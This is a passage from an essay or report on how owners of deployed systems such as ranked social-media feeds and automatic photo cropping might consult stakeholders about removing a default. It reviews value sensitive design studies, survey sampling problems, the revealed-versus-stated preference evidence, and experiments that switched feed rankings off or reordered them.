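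The researchers applied the rule less strictly. They kept the one system nobody disliked and added others so that patients could choose from a set. The wristband that calls for help was a good addition because its ratings were almost unrelated to those of the first system. The implant that detects emergencies was a poorer one because it tended to appeal to the same people as the first system. They added the ultraviolet tattoo third because the two patients who liked it liked neither of the other two. Nine of the 11 patients liked at least one system in the resulting set, and the other two liked none of the eight systems.

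This set contains two systems that 27% of patients disliked. Denning and colleagues had in effect stopped letting patients veto individual options and instead checked that every patient had an acceptable one. They acknowledge the drawbacks of offering several systems, which include regulatory approval for each, extra equipment and training, and delays while emergency staff work out which system a patient has. A platform that offers several feeds faces milder versions of these drawbacks, but it also needs a default feed because many users will never choose one. Doctors can avoid this problem by asking each patient to choose before the operation.

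The ratings also recorded dislike, which is broader than strong objection. One participant found the visible tattoo too "busy". Another, who was Jewish, said a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp to her. Counting both as dislikes loses the distinction the rule depends on. The study also left out hospital staff, who would have to get past the security in an emergency. In later thesis work on heart devices, Denning consulted medical providers as well as patients.

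The third project came closest to removing something. In *Parenting from the pocket* (2010), Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues asked "what, if anything, should be built" to help parents keep teenagers safe through their phones. They wrote about 20 value scenarios, then interviewed nine pairs of parents and teenagers about which kinds of information an app should share always, sometimes or never. They used dams and flows to identify when an app should not collect certain data about teenagers and pass it on to their parents. An owner could offer the same three answers when asking people about a default, such as automatic article summaries. A reply like "never for medical news" is more useful than a general dislike of summaries.

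The rule also does not specify which group to use when calculating the percentage, and in a sample this small the choice can change the result. One objecting teenager is about 6% of the 18 people interviewed, below the usual threshold, but 11% of the nine teenagers, above it.

### Applying the rule to a default

Suppose a photo-sharing company interviews 100 people chosen at random, and eight of them strongly object to its automatic crop. The 95% interval, the range of true shares reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 4% to 15%. This interval contains the whole threshold range of 7 to 10%, so the company cannot tell from this sample whether to remove the crop.

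A large company can afford a bigger sample. About 700 people would reduce the margin of error to two percentage points, and about 2,800 would reduce it to one. But no amount of data can show where to set the threshold. If the true share is 8%, the crop fails with a threshold of 7% and passes with one of 10%.

The rule causes a larger problem when the company applies it to every option. Suppose the company is considering a better automatic crop, an automatic crop with an off switch, a manual cropping tool and the uncropped picture. A different 8% of people strongly objects to each, so 32% strongly object to one option and 68% strongly object to none. A threshold of 7% would still eliminate all four options, including the replacement default, while a threshold of 10% would eliminate none.

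If the rule rejects every option, designers of a new product can decide not to build it, but the owner of a photo service still has to show something in the preview, and showing the whole picture is one of the rejected options. In practice, the owner will probably keep whatever is already running, even though the rule rejected that too.

The result also depends on how the owner describes the options. People may strongly object to "automatic cropping" but accept "automatic cropping that you can correct before posting". A company that wants to keep a feature can keep dividing it into versions until one falls below the threshold, while a critic can describe it so broadly that it fails. Owners should therefore settle the list of options, including the replacement default, before collecting answers.

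### Counting objections differently

One repair is to give severe objections more weight. Suppose eight people find option A annoying and three find option B humiliating. If one humiliation counts as much as five annoyances, B scores 15 and A scores 8, so B is worse. If it counts as much as two, B scores 6 and A is worse. The result changes when one humiliation counts as much as about 2.7 annoyances. Researchers cannot get the right weight from a survey, because choosing it requires the kind of ethical theory that the method lacks. People who know that severe objections count for more also have a reason to exaggerate.

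Another repair is to apply a separate threshold to each group, so that the people who bear the harm are counted on their own. Imagine a survey of 950 users and 50 people who appear in photos but have no account. If 20 of the 50 strongly object to the crop, they make up 40% of their group but only 2% of the whole sample, and would fall below a single threshold. But every extra group is another chance to eliminate an option, and in a group of ten, one person's objection is enough. The owner therefore needs a reason to treat a group separately, such as Friedman and colleagues' rule of giving priority to people whom a system strongly affects.

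An owner can also ask whether objectors have a practical way to avoid the default. Suppose eight people object to an automatic crop with an off switch. Five of them post photos and would use the switch, but the other three appear in other people's photos and could not. The five object strongly to a crop without a switch, but much less to one they can turn off. If the owner counts only the three who cannot use the switch, the option passes.

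This repair suits defaults best because it depends mostly on facts. The company can measure whether people who dislike the crop find the switch and whether it does what they want. If most of them never find it, their objections should count again. The three people in other users' photos are only 3% of the sample, so the owner should also consider them separately before approving the crop.

Every option may still fail after these adjustments. The owner then has to compare the remaining objections, for instance by choosing the option to which the most strongly affected group objects least. In that case, the rule is useful for organising a judgement about harms, but it doesn't determine the decision.

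### Did anyone ask whether the recommender should exist?

Any such rule can only work with the options and values that the interviews bring out. *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) is probably the most detailed study of a commercial recommender that uses value sensitive design. It covers a Chinese platform for meals, travel and other local services, which shows people a long list of recommended shops when they open a section. The researchers reviewed earlier work, held two focus groups, and then interviewed 20 users and 10 of the platform's engineers, architects and product managers. They settled on five values: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness.

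Practitioners and users often meant different things by the same word. Engineers measured accuracy by clicks, purchases and how well the model ranked items people liked above those they did not. Users judged it by how long they took to find something good, and some distrusted the top-ranked items altogether. One user said that seeing a particular food made her feel so sick that she might eat nothing, an effect that would barely change an average over millions of clicks. On fairness, practitioners worried about whether lesser-known shops got enough exposure, while users worried mainly about paying more than other customers for the same meal.

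Users also wanted more variety and less influence from advertising, and they found explanations such as "delicious" uninformative. The platform could act on all of these complaints by tuning the recommender. But that is weak evidence that users wanted to keep it, because Chen and colleagues report no questions about whether the platform should have a recommender at all, or whether people would prefer a list sorted by distance or price. The questions they report were about which values people cared about, how well the system supported those values and how it should support them.

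The choice of participants favored the same outcome. The researchers recruited users through chat groups about such platforms and flyers in places where people ordered a lot, so they were unlikely to meet anyone who had given up on the service. They did not interview merchants, whose income can depend on their place in the list, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

Chen and colleagues also dropped controllability and autonomy from their list because participants had paid these values little attention. This may be right for restaurants. One user said the recommendations were not high-stakes and he needed only a precise list of what he wanted. But autonomy was central to the case against Twitter's crop, and dropping it reverses the logic of value dams, which protect concerns that a few people hold strongly. A filter based on how much attention a value receives can remove such a concern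 before anyone applies the dam rule.

Chen and colleagues suggest involving users earlier, as Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2018 under the name Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design. In that approach, stakeholders' feedback and their unspoken knowledge of their work guide each version of an algorithm from the early stages. This should help designers avoid building something nobody wants to use, but a project to improve an algorithm already suggests to the people who join it that there should be one.

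Research from 2025 and 2026 gives people more influence over automated selection, though mostly within the same limits. Popowski and colleagues' interviews about custom feeds and the experiments with value-based ranking both start from a ranked or filtered feed. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) proposes a larger change in who decides. It examines a shift from parental control to joint management by parents and teenagers, and extends the idea to relatives, friends and neighbours. Some people whom earlier designers would have treated as indirect stakeholders would then help set the rules.

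Comparing a new design with an old one is not enough either. In *Circle of Trust*, 17 pairs of parents and children tried a new safety app and, on the whole, preferred it to existing parental control apps. Interviews showed that families who valued privacy, trust and freedom liked the new app better, while those who valued transparency and control preferred the existing kind. The overall preference was therefore a poor guide for the second group. A comparison between two apps also cannot show whether a family would rather have neither.

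An owner could ask the missing question in a way that Friedman and colleagues recommend for value tensions, by describing two people who disagree and asking whose view is closer to the interviewee's own. One person likes the app to choose the order of posts because it saves time, while the other wants the newest posts first because she thinks no company should decide what matters. The interviewer would then ask why, and show both versions of the feed. Even so, most users would be comparing a feed they had used for years with one they had just seen in a mock-up.

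## Where asking stakeholders fails once a system is in use

When designers interview people about a planned feature, it has not yet affected anyone. Once the feature is running, it influences who is still there to answer, what they are used to and how they behave, and its owner may have reasons to keep it whatever they say. Asking stakeholders can then fail in six ways, and a larger survey fixes only some of them.

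### The people who answer are a skewed sample

The owner of a feature already in use hears first from people who complain, who tend to have more time and confidence than most users. Their complaints can expose a fault, as they did with Twitter's automatic image cropping, but they are a poor guide to its size or even its direction. Some of the people who complained to Twitter thought the software favored men, while Twitter's tests found that it chose women more often.

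A survey of current users avoids this problem but misses everyone who has left. Suppose 1,000 people use a feed that is ranked by default, and 300 of them dislike the ranking. If 200 of those 300 quit because of it, a survey of the remaining 800 finds 100 critics, or 12.5% instead of 30%. Dissatisfaction appears to have fallen even though the company has changed nothing.

Research on feeds often has the same gap. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week, followed at least 50 accounts and agreed to install a browser extension. These participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and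 colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier, used quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The quotas correct the political skew, but everyone in the sample was still an active user. The evidence on what people liked, reposted and replied to came from only 149 participants and 961 actions. The study reports that 6.8% of actions were replies. If that share applies to these 961 actions, the findings about individuals' replies rest on about 65 replies.

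A random survey can measure common opinions even on a very large platform, but it can easily miss rare harms. Chen and colleagues give the example of Meituan, a Chinese local-services platform with 510.6 million customers in 2020. A random sample of 1,000 would measure a common opinion about as precisely among 510 million people as among one million. But if a default seriously harms one user in 10,000, it harms about 51,000 people on a platform of that size, and the sample would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

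Indirect stakeholders may not be on any list a company could sample from. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) observes that research on participatory AI often focuses more on how to involve people than on whom to involve. In *From design intentions to critical practice* (2024), Pozzi and Tacq discuss software that estimates a patient's risk of opioid addiction, partly from facts such as a criminal record or a past sexual assault. A survey of the software's users would reach doctors but not patients, who suffer if a doctor trusts the score over what they say.

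One remedy is to sample what the software has done and trace the people affected. A photo service could pick cropped group photos at random and ask the people who posted them to send a short questionnaire to everyone in the picture. Some would not send it, and some would skip a person they had fallen out with, but the service would still hear from people without accounts. It could also question people as they close their accounts, and recruit extra members of small groups that a default may harm.

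A company could simulate the missing people with AI to avoid the work of finding them. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports a warning against the "illusion of artificial inclusion", in which AI surrogates replace the people whom participation is supposed to represent. The company also could not check a simulated former user's answers, even if they seemed plausible, without finding real former users.

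### People judge against the default they know

Even a perfect sample consists mostly of people who have only used one of the two defaults. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years can only guess what she would gain without it, though she knows what she would lose. Most people keep whatever default they get, so their continued use is weak evidence that they approve of it.

The old default can also influence the alternative. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so a ranking system gradually changes what a time-ordered feed contains. A woman who switches to seeing the newest posts first and finds many angry commentators may blame the new order, even though she may have followed them only because the ranking kept showing them to her.

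People's choices under the old default may also be weak evidence of how they would fare without it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, cite experiments in which people who were induced to stop using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. These experiments removed a whole service, though, and reordering its posts would probably have a smaller effect.

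Giving people information and time to discuss it can help. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, where 503 participants from the United States and India read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They were wary of agents for medical and financial tasks but more open to them if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it. That condition would have been missed if participants had only been surveyed on whether agents should handle money. Likewise, someone who opposes removing a ranking may be imagining a worse replacement than the one proposed.

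Researchers also need to know what people would have thought without the discussion. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the same lab, describes an October 2025 event with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The organisers compared the participants' results with those of control groups.

Discussing a feed is different from using it, so a company could replace the ranked feed with a time-ordered one for randomly chosen users for several weeks, then ask them and everyone else which feed they prefer. Suppose 70% of each group prefer the feed they had. People then like whatever they have, and the company has no reason from the survey to favour either default. If most people in both groups prefer the same feed, familiarity cannot explain the result. The trial should last long enough for people to unfollow accounts they no longer want.

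Habits also matter in themselves. A user who has learned to find local news in their feed at breakfast loses something when the order changes, even if they later prefer the new feed. The owner can ask users how hard the change would be and, separately, which feed they would want if they were joining today. Advance notice and a slow rollout may make the change easier, and a temporary inconvenience is not a strong reason to keep a default that does lasting harm.

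### What people say and what they do differ

The owner of a running system has detailed records of behaviour and may see little need to ask people what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from what people do *revealed preferences* and the preferences people report *stated preferences*. They have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement relies on revealed preferences.

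Milli and colleagues tested whether the two agree. In February 2023, their browser extension hid the page while it collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant. At the same time, the researchers collected the 10 newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also rated its hostility to the other side and how it made them feel about that side. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

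The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings varied among the newest tweets.

| What participants rated | Ranked tweets compared with newest |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
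| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranking than without it. When asked, however, they favoured the ranking only slightly overall and were against it for political tweets. An owner who looked only at time spent would have had no reason to change how the feed handled politics.

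Kleinberg and colleagues offer an explanation that does not assume the company is greedy. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, but the guest might be hoping someone will take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform at all.

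Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post makes the impulsive self want one more, which the paper calls "moreishness".

The average visit then has this length and this net benefit to the user:

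length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user values, and the second covers the time she spends after the point where she would rather have stopped. If the benefit would be negative, she stays away. The table applies the formulas to a user with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | Average posts per visit | Net benefit to the user |
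|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer (*q* = 6/7, *p* = 0) | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 2/3) | 7 | 0.5 |
| More moreish still (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 3/4) | 0, because she quits | 0 |

A company that counts posts per visit sees the same rise from five to seven in the second and third rows, although the change in the second row helps the user and the change in the third takes away most of her benefit. If the company keeps increasing moreishness, visits lengthen to an average of 7.5 posts, where her benefit reaches zero, and then she leaves without warning. A tool that reorders the feed on a user's behalf would make the same mistake if it learned only from her behaviour, so moving control to the user's side does not solve the problem by itself.

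In the model, engaging content can benefit users, because posts that are harder to put down may also be more enjoyable. Engagement and benefit then rise together up to a point, but the owner cannot tell from the length of visits where that point is.

Some kinds of behaviour seem to reflect users' values better than others. Epstein and colleagues compared users' stated values with the values expressed in posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Likes and reposts matched users' values moderately well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly matched, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. An owner could reasonably treat a repost as better evidence of approval than a reply, though the researchers have not tested whether replies caused the mismatch they found in the feed.

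Surveys have faults too, because people can report what they value and still be wrong about whether a feed serves it. In the same study, users thought the ranking fitted their values better than it did. Democrats' own values correlated at 0.03 with the values they believed X amplified and at −0.23 with those it actually amplified.

Whether the reflective self's preferences should always take priority is also debatable. Kleinberg and colleagues assume rather than show that these are the person's actual preferences. A woman who says in a survey that she wants less celebrity gossip may enjoy some after a hard day and not regret it. Her survey answer may reflect who she would like to be or how she would like the researcher to see her.

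A practical remedy is to use each kind of evidence to correct the other. The company could ask a small random sample of users, soon after a visit, whether the time was well spent, and learn which content goes with long visits that people regret. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little extra data of this kind can help. At least in the model, whether people come back the next day is also more informative than how long they stayed, because the reflective self decides whether to return. In practice, people also open apps out of habit. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts, covering seven major platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve retention.

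### Individual answers do not add up to a verdict on collective harms

Even if a company removed every discrepancy between what its users say and what they do, it would know only what each person wants from her own feed. A feed also affects what other people write and what a society argues about.

Milli and colleagues used their data to build a third feed for each participant from the 10 tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Each reader got more of what she had asked for, but if everyone had such a feed, people might know less about those they disagree with. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, half of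 which Twitter's algorithm had selected, so a larger pool might have included more civil posts from the other side.

Effects on writers are even harder to find by asking individuals. Imagine ten writers who share 1,000 readers equally. A writer who makes her posts angrier gains 20 readers from the others, so each has a reason to do it. If all ten do, each is back to 100 readers and the feed is angrier. Each writer could truthfully say she would not want to be the only one to calm down. Adding up those answers would make the angry feed look popular with writers, even though all ten might prefer a rule that rewarded anger less.

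Ordinary experiments can miss this too. If a company removes the ranking for 1% of users, those users still see posts by people writing for the other 99%. Milli and colleagues make this point about earlier research on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents but could not show what would happen if writers adapted to a different system. A better experiment would change the default for whole communities that mostly read each other's posts, and run long enough for writers to respond.

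Value sensitive design recognises such effects in principle. *About VSD* tells designers to consider individual, group and societal levels of analysis. But designers who apply the value dam rule still count individuals. Companies could ask a deliberative forum what kind of feed would be good for everyone to have. People might answer that differently from a question about their own feeds.

An owner can sometimes protect a collective value with little sacrifice of individual preferences. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, the resulting feed greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. If the collective value conflicts more directly with individual preferences, someone has to judge how much individual satisfaction to give up for a healthier public debate.

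### Values and uses change after release

Stakeholders' answers also go out of date. The founders of value sensitive design expected new values to emerge after deployment, but de Reuver, van Wynsberghe and colleagues (2020), in *Digital platforms and responsible innovation*, argue that digital platforms pose a deeper problem. In their view, the method assumes that designers are uncertain about values because they lack knowledge that more research could supply. On a platform, some of the facts do not exist yet, because users and outside developers have not decided what they will do with it. The paper calls this *ontological uncertainty*, and even a perfect survey of stakeholders cannot resolve it.

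The main example is the ride service Uber, which tried to limit discrimination by hiding passengers' names and photos until a driver had accepted the ride. One study found that drivers then cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names. Another found that some drivers avoided certain areas or groups because they feared biased ratings from passengers, so a rating system meant to encourage good service could also encourage discrimination. Interviews before launch could hardly have measured either effect.

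De Reuver and colleagues propose repeating the conceptual, empirical and technical investigations throughout a platform's life and adding a fourth, which they call *reflexivity*, to examine which values the platform should aim at now. They distinguish this from learning how to reach existing goals more effectively. For a ranked feed, a team might learn to predict clicks better, while reflexivity would involve questioning whether clicks are the right target or whether the company should be ranking posts at all.

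They also suggest ways to do this before and after release. Before release, a company can use "moral sandboxing", in which people experiment freely with a product in an isolated environment while designers watch for harm to values they had not considered. The company can then give a trial version to selected users, and after release it monitors what people do and adjusts the rules. Trained ethicists should take part throughout, because the original designers may be too close to the project to see its faults.

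Such continuing review suits an owner deciding whether to keep a default, but the proposal still favours tuning. De Reuver and colleagues expect fundamental changes to become difficult after launch, as outside companies come to depend on a platform, so they recommend a stable core and small changes at the platform's edges. A team could then conclude that its original goal was wrong but be able to make only minor adjustments. To keep removal possible, a company could leave the replacement default running for a small share of users, which would keep it working and provide recent evidence about it.

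Severe harm can still lead to a larger change. The Chinese ride service Didi suspended its car-pooling service in August 2018 after two women who had used the platform were raped and killed. A review that begins only after such events is too late to protect the people harmed.

De Reuver and colleagues assign the work to the platform's owner and say that outside scholars should not have to suggest the remedies. Pozzi and Tacq object that this offers little practical help when the owner does nothing. They want people with little formal influence, such as patient activists, to be able to use the method's tools too. Their model is Turkopticon, which adds workers' reviews to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, so that other workers can decide whether a task is worth taking. Outsiders could build similar tools for a feed, which would help the people who install them but could not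 change what everyone else sees.

### Consultation may have no power over the outcome

Turkopticon was useful partly because workers did not have to wait for Amazon to act on their opinions. Most consultation leaves the decision with the company that asked. *Power to the People?* (2022) traces the corporate use of participatory design to American companies that made office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. These companies involved workers to improve products and save time and money, and the process was very unlikely to give them more power.

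Critics argue that much work on AI repeats this pattern. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warns of "participation-washing", in which a company involves people mainly for appearances. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes experts who define the problem, choose the measures and control updates while the public gives feedback "without decision rights". Such a process can be worse than none if it legitimises existing authority, a concern about pseudo-participation reported in *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism. For example, a company that consulted journalists about the wording of its news app's AI summaries could later claim that they supported having summaries at all.

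OpenAI's 2025 public consultation led to changes in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its AI should behave, but the company decided which changes to adopt. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible AI responses to selected prompts. Researchers compared these rankings with those a model produced by applying the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, the team drafted possible changes to the rules. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility.

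OpenAI defends the review by pointing to risks that participants could not see in single conversations, such as mass political manipulation. This is reasonable, because people who judge isolated examples are not well placed to set rules for a whole service. But the company admits that it did not check the final proposals with participants, and that a partly automated process may not seem legitimate enough. Participants influenced the rules but had no power to insist on a change.

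The November 2025 forum on AI agents gave participants more time and better information. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft, and the Stanford lab announced another forum for 2026 with more companies. Its director, James Fishkin, said that involving the public builds trust and helps keep AI in line with society's values. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls public consultation an important step and lists what participants wanted, but does not commit the company to any particular change. The Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public input on AI, conceded in *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, that "usable leverage remains limited".

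One response is to move the consultation outside the company. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would keep companies from setting the agenda, but someone would still have to carry out the assembly's decisions. Public bodies, like companies, often keep control over how recommendations are carried out. In November 2026, around 150 citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic life, after discussions that included technology. According to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026), the Commission says these will feed into its work, which leaves it free to decide how.

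Giving participants a binding vote also has drawbacks. *The Right to AI* (2025) favours more public power but accepts that technical oversight and legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as healthcare. Faults in a consultation also matter more when the vote is binding, because a skewed sample or participants' unfamiliarity with an alternative would then directly affect the decision.

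A company can still make a smaller commitment that outsiders can check. Before consulting stakeholders, it can publish which results would lead it to remove the default and promise to explain any decision that departs from these criteria. If it cannot name such a result, it is researching how to tune the feature and should tell participants so.

### Which failures a better sample can repair

When the owner has heard mainly from complainers and loyal users, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise, and a more representative one makes it apply to the right people. But better sampling doesn't help people judge a feed they have never used, so the owner needs a trial in which they use the alternative for a while. An experiment can also show whether a new target leads to fewer regretted visits, or whether writers in a community become less hostile when the ranking stops rewarding anger.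 Even a sound result describes the system and its users at one time, so the owner has to repeat this work as uses change.

Even the best experiment would leave some disagreements unresolved. Suppose a trial finds that when a ranking is removed, people lose ten minutes a day but see more views from the other side. The trial cannot determine whether the trade-off is worthwhile, or whether the company is entitled to make it for them. Manders-Huits warned that counting opinions cannot settle such questions either. Delft Design for Values, a Dutch research institute, likewise holds that designers should examine whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable, as well as aim for designs that people accept.

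## What happens when a default is withdrawn or made optional

Owners now have some evidence of what removing a default would do. Researchers have switched ranked feeds off for thousands of people, switched them on for others, and tested feeds that rank posts differently. People who lose a ranked feed tend to use the platform less, but their political attitudes hardly change. The posts they see can get better or worse, depending on what the ranking had been demoting.

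### How strongly defaults hold

A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. According to Columbia Business School, where it was carried out, defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of 0.68 means that about 63% end up with an option when it is preselected and 37% when the other one is. The 95% interval for the average is 0.53 to 0.83, and the individual studies varied more widely.

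The true average is probably lower, because journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a broader meta-analysis of nudges, which are changes to how people encounter their options. That analysis had reported an average effect of 0.43, which fell to 0.04 after the correction, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Replication Index objects to treating this average as the main finding, and the blog Data Colada argues that averages across such different studies are meaningless.

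Defaults are only one kind of nudge, so 0.04 does not show how much of the 0.68 would remain after a correction. Some default effects are large. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites research in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when their employer enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. It adds that recent studies have found smaller and less consistent effects. An owner should therefore expect a default to have an effect, but measure how large it is for the feature in question.

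The same paper describes an experiment on organ donation. When donating was the default, 82% chose to donate, and when not donating was the default, 42% did. In a third group, which had to choose with nothing preselected, 79% chose to donate. The "donate" default therefore produced almost the same result as asking people directly, while the other default concealed the choice many people would have made if asked. Without the third group, nobody could have told which default came closer to people's own choices. Similarly, the owner of a ranked feed who knows only that most users keep it cannot tell whether they would choose it if nothing were preselected.

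### Switching the ranking off

In the largest test of removal, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking, from October to December 2020, around the US election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented. Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published.

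People with time-ordered feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil and hateful content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. An owner who removed the ranking to reduce hostility could have called the Facebook result a success, but the change would have made misinformation worse for an owner trying to reduce it.

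A commentary in Tech Policy Press concluded from these results that a time-ordered feed is not a reasonable alternative. Facebook users join groups and follow pages expecting the ranking to hide most of what those groups and pages post. Without it, users see every post, including those from people who post constantly to get attention. This is a good argument against removing the ranking and changing nothing else, but a weaker one against replacing it with a default that limits how often one account can appear, which the experiment did not test.

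Guess and colleagues also removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about current events. Resharing had spread some falsehoods, but more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. People can be right that a feature spreads harmful content and still overlook most of what users would lose if it were removed.

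The 2020 experiment could only show what happens to people who already have a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In 2023 X let users choose between its ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. They recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly three-quarters had started on the ranked feed. The table compares people who switched feeds with similar people who kept the same one.

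| At the end of the trial | Began in order of time: stayed | Began in order of time: moved to ranking | Began with ranking: stayed | Began with ranking: moved to order of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 77% | 82% | 81% | 79% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
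| Followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Switching the ranking on changed all four outcomes by a statistically significant amount, and switching it off changed none of them. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

The difference probably arose because people kept following accounts they had found through the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds that participants would have seen after the trial. These feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for participants who had started without a ranked feed and used one during the trial than for those who had never switched. An owner who wants removal to undo the ranking's influence may therefore have to help people review whom they follow as well as change the order of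 posts.

Another possible explanation is that the people who started on the time-ordered feed, who had chosen it, respond differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they cannot rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

The two experiments also point to different effects of removal on the quality of information. On X, news organisations supplied 27% of posts in the time-ordered feed but only 11% in the ranked one, while political activists supplied 22% in the time-ordered feed and 27% in the ranked one. Removal would therefore have given X's users more journalism, whereas it gave Facebook's users more untrustworthy content. The measures differ, since a news organisation can be untrustworthy, but both results make sense if the two companies' rankings were suppressing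 different things. A platform's owner therefore cannot assume that removal will have the same effect as it did on another platform, or on an earlier version of its own.

### Changing the order and keeping the ranking

Two recent trials tested tuning the default instead of removing it. In both, volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds before displaying them, so the researchers could test rankings that no company offered.

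*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, such as support for political violence or hostility to the other party, and flagged any post with at least four. Feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

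*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, run on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. It lasted from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people. Some kept the normal ranking and the others got one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning and moved down insults and outrage. Another added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics.

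| Trial | Time spent or engagement | What people saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Substantially less time | More untrustworthy content, and less hateful content on Facebook | No significant change |
| Ranking off, X, 2023 | Slightly less engagement, not statistically significant | More news organisations, fewer activists | No significant change |
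| Hostile posts moved down, X, 2024 | No significant change | 91% less exposure to flagged posts | Feelings about the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale |
| Five alternative rankings, three platforms, 2024–25 | Per day, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X | More constructive posts, surprising political posts or news, depending on the version | Gap in warmth between the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

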